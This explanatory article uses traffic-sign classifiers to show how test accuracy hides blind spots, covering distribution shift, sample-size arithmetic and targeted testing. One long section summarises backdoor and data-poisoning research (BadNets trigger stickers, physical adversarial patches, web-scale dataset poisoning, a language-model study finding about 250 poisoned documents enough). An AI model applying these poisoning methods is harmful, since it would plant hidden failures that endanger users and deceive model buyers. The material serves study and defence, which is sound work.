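# Why ordinary tests miss a classifier's errors on unusual but legitimate inputs, and how to find them

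## What does a test score measure, and what is a blind spot?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that label a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". Modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and developers judge them mostly by accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. A classifier with an accuracy above 99% can still be wrong almost every time on some narrow kind of input, such as stop signs in snow. Researchers call such a weakness a blind spot.

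Traffic signs make a good running example because they are simple objects with undisputed meanings and have a well-documented public benchmark. To build it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) drove around Germany with a camera, recorded about ten hours of video, cut out the road signs and labelled them by hand. This gave them 51,840 small images in 43 classes, such as stop, yield and the various speed limits. They then split the images at random, putting about three quarters in the training set and the remaining 12,630 in the test set.

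The best entry in the competition was a committee of neural networks. A neural network uses the pixel values of an image to compute a score for each of the 43 labels, and the highest score wins. The scores depend on a large number of adjustable parameters. During training, a program feeds in a labelled image, compares the scores with the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Each network in the committee went through the training images about 25 times, with the images randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled by small amounts. Nobody wrote down a rule like "red octagon means stop". The network ends up with some rule that fits the training images, but nobody knows offhand what that rule is.

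A network with enough parameters can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of how well it will classify new ones. A separate test set is therefore needed. The committee classified 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, which leaves about 68 errors. The best human in the same experiment scored 99.22%.

### The assumption behind the score

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write the test error of a classifier f on a test set S as

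L_S(f) = (1/|S|) · Σ 1[f(x) ≠ y]

where x is an image, y is its correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus this number. Anyone who wants to put the classifier in a car cares about a different quantity, L_D(f), the probability of an error on a fresh example from D. Here D is the deployment distribution: the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, that reaches the classifier in use. Nobody can compute L_D(f) directly, so L_S(f) stands in for it.

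A test score is a sound substitute for performance in use if the test examples come independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The two then differ only by sampling error, which Recht and colleagues put at no more than one percentage point in either direction for 10,000 test images, with 95% confidence. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain why the shared distribution matters. A classifier cannot tell a cause from a coincidence. If training and test examples share a distribution, every correlation in the training set also appears in the test set, so relying on a coincidence doesn't lower the classifier's score. That score predicts performance in use as long as the coincidence holds there too.

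*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) separates the assumption into two parts: the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the training inputs, and the relation between input and label stays the same. For traffic signs, the second part is fairly safe, since a stop sign means stop whether or not there is snow on it, but the mix of inputs changes.

The images also need to be independent. Consecutive frames from a moving car are nearly identical, which is why Stallkamp and colleagues put all images of each physical sign in the same subset. But they kept 30 images per sign, so the 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs. Images of one of these, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign in harsh light, account for more than 15% of the committee's errors.

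### How test sets come to differ from the road

The German images were all taken in daytime, in March, October and November 2010. Such restrictions usually have a practical reason. For example, *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (Tabernik and Skočaj, 2019) used photographs from an inventory of signs for road maintenance, a job for which it made sense to work by day and avoid bad weather. Newer collections are far broader but still uneven. The collection in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers more than 60 countries and includes thunderstorms and hail, but clear weather dominates it, with 176,238 sequences.

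Stallkamp and colleagues then cleaned the data, starting with 144,769 images of 2,416 signs in 70 classes. They dropped every sign with fewer than 30 frames and every class with fewer than nine signs, which left 43 classes and a little over 1,700 signs. A sign can have few frames because the car was moving fast or because something hid the sign until the last moment, so the 30-frame minimum probably removed signs that had been hidden this way.

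Recht and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from the same source and by the same procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. The ranking of the models barely changed in either version, so the original test set was still useful for comparing models, even though it was a poor guide to how often any of them would be wrong.

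A third difficulty is that the test set nearly always comes from the same pool as the training set. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) matched the mix of sign classes across their splits so that rare classes would not be missing from the smaller ones. That is good practice, but anything the pool lacks is still missing from both the training and test sets. Even large, varied pools have distinctive quirks, and a test set drawn from one shares them. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a neural network had to tell which of three such image collections a picture came from, and it was right 84.7% of the time on images it had not seen, where guessing would give 33%.

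In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) tested a traffic-sign classifier on images from outside the pool. The network, trained on the German photographs, scored 99.9% on the benchmark's own held-out images. On computer-generated images of the same 43 classes, with faded colours, dirt, and grey rectangles that imitate worn stickers, it scored 89.4% or 87.4%, depending on the rendering software. It scored 77.1% on another group's synthetic signs. Some of that drop may be due to the images being artificial, but probably not all of it, because a network trained only on Sielemann and colleagues' synthetic signs scored about 98% on the real photographs.

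An average over thousands of typical images hardly changes when a classifier fails completely on a rare kind of image. Sculley and colleagues think that ordinary classifiers have often been used where the assumption doesn't hold, with "only modest harm". That may well be right on average, but we would expect modest average harm whether or not the classifiers failed on rare kinds of image.

### Four kinds of input

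A sign classifier on the road receives four kinds of input, and an error means something different for each. Most inputs are typical, like a clean, upright stop sign on a pole in decent light. Test sets consist almost entirely of these.

An input is unusual but legitimate if it is rare or absent in the test set, has a clear correct label, and is part of the classifier's job to handle. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports on a 2020 talk in which Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, described stop signs waved by construction workers, attached to the sides of school buses, or half covered by leaves. Tesla's system had trouble with the leaf-covered signs in particular. A stop sign with a sticker on it is another example. Researchers call a change in the appearance of a known class "covariate shift", and they generally expect the classifier to handle such inputs. *OpenOOD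 v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still label "dog".

Other inputs are designed to cause an error. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* describes experiments in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel inserted a few frames of a stop sign into a digital billboard's video, to make driver-assistance systems react to a sign that was not there. A photograph might not show whether a sticker on a stop sign is an unusual but legitimate case, such as one a bored teenager put there, or an attack, with a pattern computed to defeat a particular classifier.

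Finally, some inputs lie outside the task because no label on the list is right. Signs from the 27 classes that Stallkamp and colleagues dropped still stand along German roads. A classifier with 43 labels will give each of these signs one of those labels, when the only good response would be to decline. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for spotting such inputs, calls the arrival of new classes semantic shift, to distinguish it from a change in appearance alone. Some cases are borderline. The news site Futurism reported on a Tesla that kept braking on the same stretch of road because a billboard there showed a large stop sign. Whether "stop sign" is the wrong label depends on whether the task is to recognise the picture or to tell the car what to do.

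The correct answer for an unusual but legitimate input is one of the labels the classifier can choose, and a person would usually pick it easily. No attacker designed the input to fool the classifier, so an error on it is a defect in the classifier.

### Blind spots and scattered errors

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give a formal definition. Take a classifier f, a set D of labelled images (here a finite data set, not the distribution above), and a measure of performance p, such as accuracy. A blind spot is a set of images Ψ within D that is coherent and for which

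p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ)

where D∖Ψ means all the images in D that are not in Ψ, and ≪ means "is much less than". Coherent means that a single concept which people can understand unites the images, as "stop signs in snow" does. A subset of this kind is also called a slice.

The definition requires coherence because any classifier's accuracy on its own errors is zero. Grouping the committee's 68 errors together therefore doesn't help predict how it will do on the next image. Plumb and colleagues point out that even a coherent set can mislead if it leaves out the classifier's successes. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. Someone who looks only at the other 10% will find a coherent set with an accuracy of zero, and may conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people. The slice has to contain every image that fits the description, including the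 ones the classifier gets right.

To judge whether accuracy on a slice is low enough to make it a blind spot, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) subtracts it from the accuracy on the whole set and compares the gap with a threshold, such as 20 percentage points. Many ordinary differences in accuracy are smaller than that. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of networks on 454 classes of signs from around the world. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 92.6% overall and 87.7% on images less than 30 pixels across. CLIP, a model that had also learned from captions, scored 95.3% overall and 93.1% on the small images. Small images are a weak slice for both models, but most people would not call them a blind spot.

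The definition makes Ψ a subset of D, which is a serious limitation for rare inputs. If D contains no images of stop signs behind leaves, no calculation on D can reveal that the classifier fails on them. The failure is still real, so it makes sense to extend the definition to every input the classifier may receive in use, even though nobody has labelled images for many of these inputs.

Blind spots deserve more worry than the same number of scattered errors because of what happens on repetition. A car films a sign many times as it approaches, and software that links the frames can make up for a reading that goes wrong for a moment. If the German committee's errors fell at random, at its rate of 0.54%, three wrong readings in a row would occur about once in six million tries. They did not fall at random. The committee misread half the images of that one right-of-way sign, and it was the half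 in which over-exposure had washed out most of the yellow centre. A sticker, likewise, stays on the sign for the whole approach. It is there again the next morning, for every car that runs the same classifier. (Where a classifier gets only one look, as with a single medical scan, a scattered error can do just as much damage to the person concerned.)

Knowing about a systematic error also lets developers respond in a targeted way, which a list of unrelated mistakes does not. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a company that knows its system misses stop signs in snow can collect more pictures in snowy regions or delay the release there.

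Natural blind spots arise unintentionally, often from gaps and coincidences in the training data. Someone can also plant a blind spot by altering the training examples or their labels, a practice known as data poisoning. For research, Plumb and colleagues mislabelled every training image in chosen slices, which produced classifiers that were about 99% accurate outside those slices and almost always wrong inside them.

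## How can a classifier pass its test and still misread a stop sign with a sticker?

The simplest way is for whoever trains the classifier to teach it the mistake on purpose. In 2017 a group at New York University did this with a traffic-sign model. It classified ordinary signs about as well as a normally trained model, but it classified stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them as speed-limit signs about nine times in ten. *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, calls such a network a BadNet, though "backdoored network" is the more common name. A backdoor is an error deliberately trained into a model that occurs when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger (here the yellow square).

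### Who controls the training

Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so many people have someone else do it. Gu and colleagues consider two arrangements. In one, a buyer sends a trainer the training images and the network's design (the number of layers and their size), and gets the finished parameters back. In the other, the buyer downloads an already trained network and adapts it to a new task. In both cases, the buyer holds back some labelled images as a validation set, which serves as the test set here, and accepts the network if its accuracy on them reaches a target.

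A dishonest trainer can train the network almost any way they like, as long as it keeps the design the buyer asked for and reaches the target. The trainer never sees the validation images. Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned the training data in their experiments, although they sometimes adjusted the training settings too. Poisoning requires less control than their scenario gives the trainer, so someone who could only add examples to the training set might manage much the same thing.

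Downloading was a fairly open route at the time. Gu and colleagues looked at 27 listings in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks, and found that 20 had no checksum, the short code that lets a user detect whether a file has changed. One popular network had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments under it mentioned this. (They suspected that its owner had forgotten to update the code.)

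### What the poisoned examples teach

The attacker adds training pictures that show the trigger and carry the wrong label, such as a stop sign with a yellow square, labelled "speed limit". Training then goes ahead as usual. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, who tried the same idea on face recognition, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts. In slightly simplified notation it is

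Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + Σ ℓ(f(x′_j), t)

where ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer of the classifier f gets further from the given label. The first sum covers the ordinary images x_i with their correct labels y_i. The second covers the images x′_j that show the trigger, all with the attacker's label t. The training program treats both sums alike. "A stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit" is one more regularity in the data, and a very reliable one. (Networks also pick up rules of this sort from coincidences that nobody planted.)

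One network can satisfy both sums because they hardly conflict. Ordinary stop signs have no yellow square, so the network can label them "stop" and label stickered ones "speed limit" without contradicting any training label. The two sums would have conflicted if the training set had contained hundreds of real stop signs with yellow notes and the right label. A feature that is rare in the ordinary data therefore makes a good trigger.

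The network also needs enough capacity to learn the exception. An attacker who could change the network's design could build it from three parts: a network that gives the ordinary labels, another that gives the attacker's labels, and a third that detects the trigger and picks between them. The buyer would notice the extra parts, but Gu and colleagues found that the original design could do all of this with different parameters alone. In a network that classified handwritten digits, some of the small pattern detectors in the first layer seemed to detect only the trigger. The sign network had no such detectors in its early layers, but three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was there.

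### The results for digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on a network that reads digits. Without a backdoor, the network misread 0.5% of the test digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, after they had checked that this pixel was dark in every ordinary image. They ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example to make a network read a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5. The backdoored networks misread between 0.45% and 0.67% of ordinary digits. On digits with the bright pixel, they gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time. In another version, which turned each digit into the next one up, the error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than without the backdoor.

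For road signs, Gu and colleagues used a detector, a program that finds the signs in a street photograph and labels each one. They trained it on 8,612 images from the United States, in which signs were labeled stop, speed limit or warning. They tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note, and they used software to place it on the sign.

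| Detector | Accuracy on all signs, no sticker | Accuracy on speed-limit signs, no sticker | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not given |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

These figures come from the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. Its introduction reports a loss of accuracy on clean images of less than 1%, which is right for the yellow square and the flower but not for the bomb. The detector triggered by the bomb also did much worse on plain speed-limit signs, which might have made a buyer suspicious if they had an untampered detector for comparison.

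But that weakness may have come from how the images happened to be divided. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's code page reports a rerun with a slightly different implementation and a different split between training and test images. In the rerun, the detector trained with the bomb sticker scored 84.1% on plain speed-limit signs, slightly above the 83.3% of the detector trained without triggers. The detectors trained with triggers read 90.9% to 92.1% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the trigger, compared with under 1.5% for the detector trained without them.

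Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one sign, but it showed that a trigger added by software during training could also work as a piece of paper on a street sign.

The researchers then tested what happens when a user downloads the network trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. The user keeps the layers that pick out visual features and retrains the rest from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. When the downloaded network was clean, the retrained one classified 72.7% of plain Swedish signs and 70.2% of stickered ones correctly. When the downloaded network was backdoored, those figures were 74.9% and 61.6%. A user who tested only on plain signs would have preferred the backdoored network.

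The summary of *BadNets* gives an average accuracy drop of 25% after retraining. That figure seems to refer to a strengthened version of the network, in which Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger before passing the network on. This version classified 45.1% of stickered signs correctly, about 25 percentage points below the network without the backdoor, and its accuracy on plain signs fell to 68.3%.

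### Why the buyer's check misses the fault

The buyer's validation set contains only ordinary signs, without the trigger, so the network's accuracy on it doesn't depend on how the network would classify a sign with a sticker. The poisoning hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary signs. If the buyer had required 85% accuracy, the clean detector and all three backdoored ones would have passed.

A larger validation set from the same source does not help, because it contains no triggers either. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that, for object detectors in general, a validation set alone will not reveal a backdoor.

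A buyer can and should test some signs with stickers, but would have to choose the right sticker to find the backdoor. Backdoors can be quite specific. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that phrases merely resembling a language model's trigger mostly failed to activate its backdoor. Similarly, a classifier might correctly read a hundred stop signs with white stickers or graffiti and still misread one with the yellow square. Researchers have developed methods for recovering a trigger from the model itself, but have also proved that some triggers cannot be found.

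A stop sign with a sticker is a legitimate input because such signs are common and people know what they mean. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows a handful of real stop signs from a public photo collection, some with stickers or graffiti and some partly hidden by the elements. A person would be very unlikely to mistake any of them for something else, but the object detector did. The detector that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor recognised 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square sticker, compared with 87.8% or 89.7% of plain ones (the paper gives both figures). So the sticker leaves most signs recognisable, and the backdoored detector misread them because of its training.

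### Stickers made to fool an honest model

The best-known stickers on stop signs were designed to fool classifiers that had not been tampered with. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained two sign classifiers normally, then used full access to the parameters to compute a pattern of black and white patches that would change the answer from "stop" to a speed limit. They printed the patches and stuck them on a real stop sign. One of the classifiers misread the sign as "speed limit 45" in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from an approaching car.

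The patches were shaped to look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and ignore. A computed pattern like this exploits weaknesses the classifier already had, and random graffiti is unlikely to match it. With a backdoor, the attacker first chooses a sticker and then trains the classifier to respond to it. That sticker can be one that people put on signs for their own reasons, so the error may occur without the attacker placing anything on the sign.

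In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' photographs and videos of signs with computed stickers. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as plain ones. Lu and colleagues argued that Eykholt and colleagues had made the attack too easy by cropping each image to the sign before classifying it. A car's camera captures the whole street, so a detector has to find the sign first. It never places the box around the sign exactly, so the sticker pattern's position and size vary each time, which probably disrupts its effect.

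Cropping accounted for part of the effect. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images more loosely and at random, the share classified as the intended speed limit fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. Both classifiers still gave a wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector. Two months later, the same group showed such patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), although Faster R-CNN still reliably detected the original stickered signs. Then, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues computed new stickers that allowed for changes in the sign's size and position. YOLO missed the sign with these stickers in 63.5% of outdoor video frames.

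Cars on the market have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published attacks on four commercial car models. The attack had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, though some functions failed every time. The attacks probably had so little effect because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker can hide a stop sign only if it works whenever the car might detect the sign. The same memory should give some protection against a backdoor if the trigger fails in a few frames.

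A more basic doubt is whether computed stickers matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that a vandal could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. This seems a fair reply to Eykholt and colleagues, but it has less force against a backdoor, which doesn't require a vandal.

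Lu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to *BadNets* either. Gu and colleagues poisoned a Faster R-CNN detector, which learned the trigger from signs of many sizes, with the sticker scaled to each sign.

### Physical triggers and public data since 2017

A single photograph of a Post-it note doesn't show how well physical triggers work in general. Li, Zhai and colleagues found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) that backdoors become much less effective when the trigger looks different or sits in a different place than it did in training, as tends to happen with real objects.

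Training on photographs of the real object seems to help the attack. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and coloured dot stickers, and used the pictures to poison face-recognition networks. With one type of network, six of the seven objects triggered the attack at least 98% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 98% or more. With the other two types, accuracy on ordinary faces fell to around 90% for several objects. Earrings were a poor trigger for all three types, because the networks relied little on the edge of the face. The attacker also had to supply a large share of the training data, 15 to 25%.

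Results for street scenes are mixed. Ma and colleagues used natural objects as triggers for four object detectors and found that the backdoors kept working across 19 real-world videos, despite changes in distance, angle and lighting. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that real traffic cones set off a lane detector's backdoor in 57 of 100 photographs, fewer than in simulation. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a driving model that takes both pictures and text. The trigger combined a cue in the text with wall graffiti added to the images by software. None of the model's scores on clean inputs fell, and most rose slightly.

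In most of these experiments the researchers controlled the training data, which an outsider usually doesn't. But many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and the pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million, for $60. They knew of no such attack actually happening. They warned the maintainers of the ten collections they had studied, and six added checks that downloaded pictures match the originals.

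The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data, so a share of 0.01% could still be harmful despite being far below 15 or 25%. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in any of them, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. These models generate text, and their backdoor made them produce gibberish, so the number 250 may not hold for a classifier of road signs.

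## How much can an average hide, and how many tests would reveal a rare failure?

Accuracy on a mixed set of inputs is a weighted average. If the inputs divide into slices that don't overlap, and slice k makes up a share w_k of them, the overall accuracy is

A = Σ w_k · a_k

where a_k is the classifier's accuracy on slice k. Suppose a classifier reads 99% of plain stop signs correctly and misreads every stop sign with a sticker. If 0.1% of stop signs have stickers, its accuracy is 0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 0% = 98.90%. Where 5% have them, it is 94.05%. On a test set with no stickers the classifier scores 99%, and it would score the same if it read stickered signs perfectly.

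The real share probably varies a lot from place to place. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) used photographs of more than 97,000 signs along state roads in Utah. An operator found vandalism on about 1.5% of all the signs and 1.7% of the red ones. These figures include paint, dents and gunshots, so stickers alone must be rarer. The rate was 0.88% in urban areas and 2.15% in rural ones, so a classifier that failed on every vandalised sign would be more than one percentage point less accurate on rural signs than on urban ones.

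### What a held-out test guarantees

A held-out test does guarantee something about the average. Take a fixed classifier and n test examples drawn independently from a distribution D. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test error L_S lies more than ε away from the true error L_D:

P(|L_S − L_D| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound for neural networks this way. The network's size and design don't affect the bound, because the inequality covers any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, and each test image contributes a 0 or a 1.

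To estimate accuracy within a margin of ε, a tester needs n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) test examples, where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than ε. In the examples from *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence requires 185 images, while a margin of one point at 99% confidence requires 26,492.

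The classifier has to be final before it is tested. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that the rule gives no automatic guarantee when the same sample was used for both training and evaluation. Developers also weaken the guarantee when they keep adjusting a classifier until its test score goes up.

In the example, stickers on 0.1% of signs lower the overall accuracy by 0.1 points, and the margin of 1.4 points is about 14 times as large. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it has to hold for any accuracy. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that it becomes extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. The margin on a proportion a is usually approximated as 1.96 · √(a(1−a)/n), where n is the number of tests. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday pictures, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives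 margins of roughly 0.6 points at 90% accuracy and 0.3 points at 97%. At 99% the margin is 0.2 points, still twice the effect of the stickers.

Even an exact accuracy score would not show whether the errors are concentrated on signs with stickers. A classifier that reads 98.90% of stop signs correctly, whether or not they have stickers, has the same overall accuracy as the one that misreads every sign with a sticker.

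### The chance of meeting a rare slice

If a slice makes up a share p of images, a random image falls outside it with probability 1−p, and n independent images all do with probability (1−p)^n. If stickered signs make up 0.1% of images, a test set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

If a fraction p of signs have stickers, the chance that n randomly chosen images of signs include none with stickers is (1−p)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. If 0.1% of signs have stickers, a tester needs about 3,000 images.

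Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors often use it in reverse. If none of n patients had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, during a boom in keyhole surgery when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths.

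One misread stickered sign among 3,000 signs would hardly reveal the fault, because the classifier also misreads about 30 of the plain signs and the stickered one looks like another of these errors.

### The cost of measuring the slice

Measuring accuracy on the slice takes far more test images than finding a single example from it. Solving the approximation above for n gives n = 1.96² · a(1−a)/ε². For an accuracy a near 90% and a margin ε of five points, n is about 138. If only one sign in a thousand has a sticker, a tester would have to draw about 138,000 random images to get that many examples.

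| Share of stop signs with stickers | Overall accuracy | Random images for a 95% chance of one sticker | Random images for 138 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.90% | about 3,000 | about 138,000 |
| 1.7% | 97.32% | about 175 | about 8,100 |
| 5% | 94.05% | about 60 | about 2,800 |

A total failure takes fewer tests to establish. If a classifier misreads ten stickered signs out of ten, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy on such signs is below 26%. At the lowest share, 1 stickered sign per 1,000 images, finding ten still takes about 10,000 random images.

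*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. Estimating their rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which 100 cars driving day and night would need 400 years to cover.

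In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts this reasoning but asks why the test should use only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. That is a fair point, but a fleet that large would presumably belong to customers, who would be exposed to the failures the test was meant to find.

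Benchmark builders face the same shortage. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems, includes one about spotting toxic online comments. It scores classifiers by worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of a set of named groups of comments. To measure this well enough, the designers tripled the size of the test set and merged some groups. They left out comments that mention mental illness because there were too few, though classifiers seemed to do better on those than on the other groups.

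A merged group can hide a weak one, just as the overall average does. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead proposes fitting one statistical model to all the groups together, which gives reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 examples. This should work if, say, darkness and stickers each lower accuracy by a consistent amount. It would probably work less well for a backdoor that only one kind of sticker triggers.

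### Targeted samples

A tester who already suspects that stickers cause errors can look for 138 stickered stop signs and label only those. Random sampling would need a thousand times as many labels if stickered signs made up 0.1% of the data. Finding the signs also takes work, but a rough search through existing photographs takes less work than careful labelling.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The search started with logs from 6,391,012 miles of driving. Automatic rules and a model that handles both images and text picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People reviewed these and kept roughly 30%, or 0.03% of the total.

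The rules covered categories the researchers had defined beforehand, such as construction zones, cyclists, and animals or furniture on the road. Two other categories were for difficult scenes that people had picked by hand and for everything else. But the rules relied on automatic labels for the objects in each scene, so they could easily have missed an object that the labelling software failed to recognise.

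Counting frequencies can help choose the categories. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a set of 1,000 nine-second driving scenes, built partly by ranking the scenes in an older collection by how common they were. Night driving qualified as rare because 88% of the scenes were in daylight. This works only for features that somebody has recorded, so stickers on signs will not appear in the ranking if nobody has noted which signs have them.

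A targeted sample also has the wrong mix of inputs for estimating accuracy in use. Say the testers collect 1,000 stop signs, half of them with stickers, and the classifier misreads 5 of the plain signs and all 500 of the others. Its raw accuracy is 49.5%, far below what a driver would experience. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each example the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is how often such an example occurs in the deployment distribution and q(x) is how often it occurs in the sample. Here a plain sign gets the weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, and a stickered one gets 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weighted error is (5 × 1.998 + 500 × 0.002)/1,000, or 1.10%, which gives back the accuracy of 98.90%.

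The testers have to get the share of stickered signs from somewhere else, such as a road survey. With a share of 5%, the same thousand images give an accuracy of 94.05%. The share can also change over time. A field study for North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT) found that people damaged about 1.3% of the inspected signs beyond repair each year. If the sample contains no images from some slice, q(x) is zero there, and weighting cannot make up for the missing images.

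*Active Testing* (2021) applies weights to a slightly different problem, in which testers have plenty of images but can label only some. Labelling the images that the classifier is least certain about would make its error look too high, since those images tend to be harder. Suitable weights remove this bias, and the estimate then needs far fewer labels than it would if the images were chosen at random. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) also aims to estimate the average loss over a given pool of images accurately.

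Even a precise average can hide rare failures. Choosing images by the classifier's uncertainty might also miss the worst errors, because a classifier can be confident and wrong, as the backdoored detector was about the Post-it note.

Testers can create rare situations at will in a simulator. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) sets out to estimate the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold, given an assumed distribution of traffic conditions. The assumed distribution matters in the same way as the sticker share. If it includes no stickers, running more simulations will not reveal the fault.

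### Near-duplicate images

The number of tests in all these formulas means the number of independent examples, and many test sets have fewer of those than their size suggests. The German benchmark's 12,630 test images show only 421 physical signs. If 0.1% of signs had stickers, a test set of 421 signs would include no stickers about 66% of the time. If the 12,630 images were independent, the chance would be about one in 300,000. The 421 signs are also spread over 43 classes, or about ten per class. Even at Utah's vandalism rate for red signs, ten stop signs would include a vandalised one only about one time in six.

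Stallkamp and colleagues knew about the problem and kept only 30 evenly spaced images per sign. Their camera had captured about 5 to 250 images of a sign, depending on the car's speed, and keeping them all would have favoured stop and yield signs, which cars pass slowly. The images of each sign differ in resolution, blur and lighting, so the test set is worth more than 421 examples for finding a fault that depends on blur, but little more than 421 for finding one that depends on a sticker.

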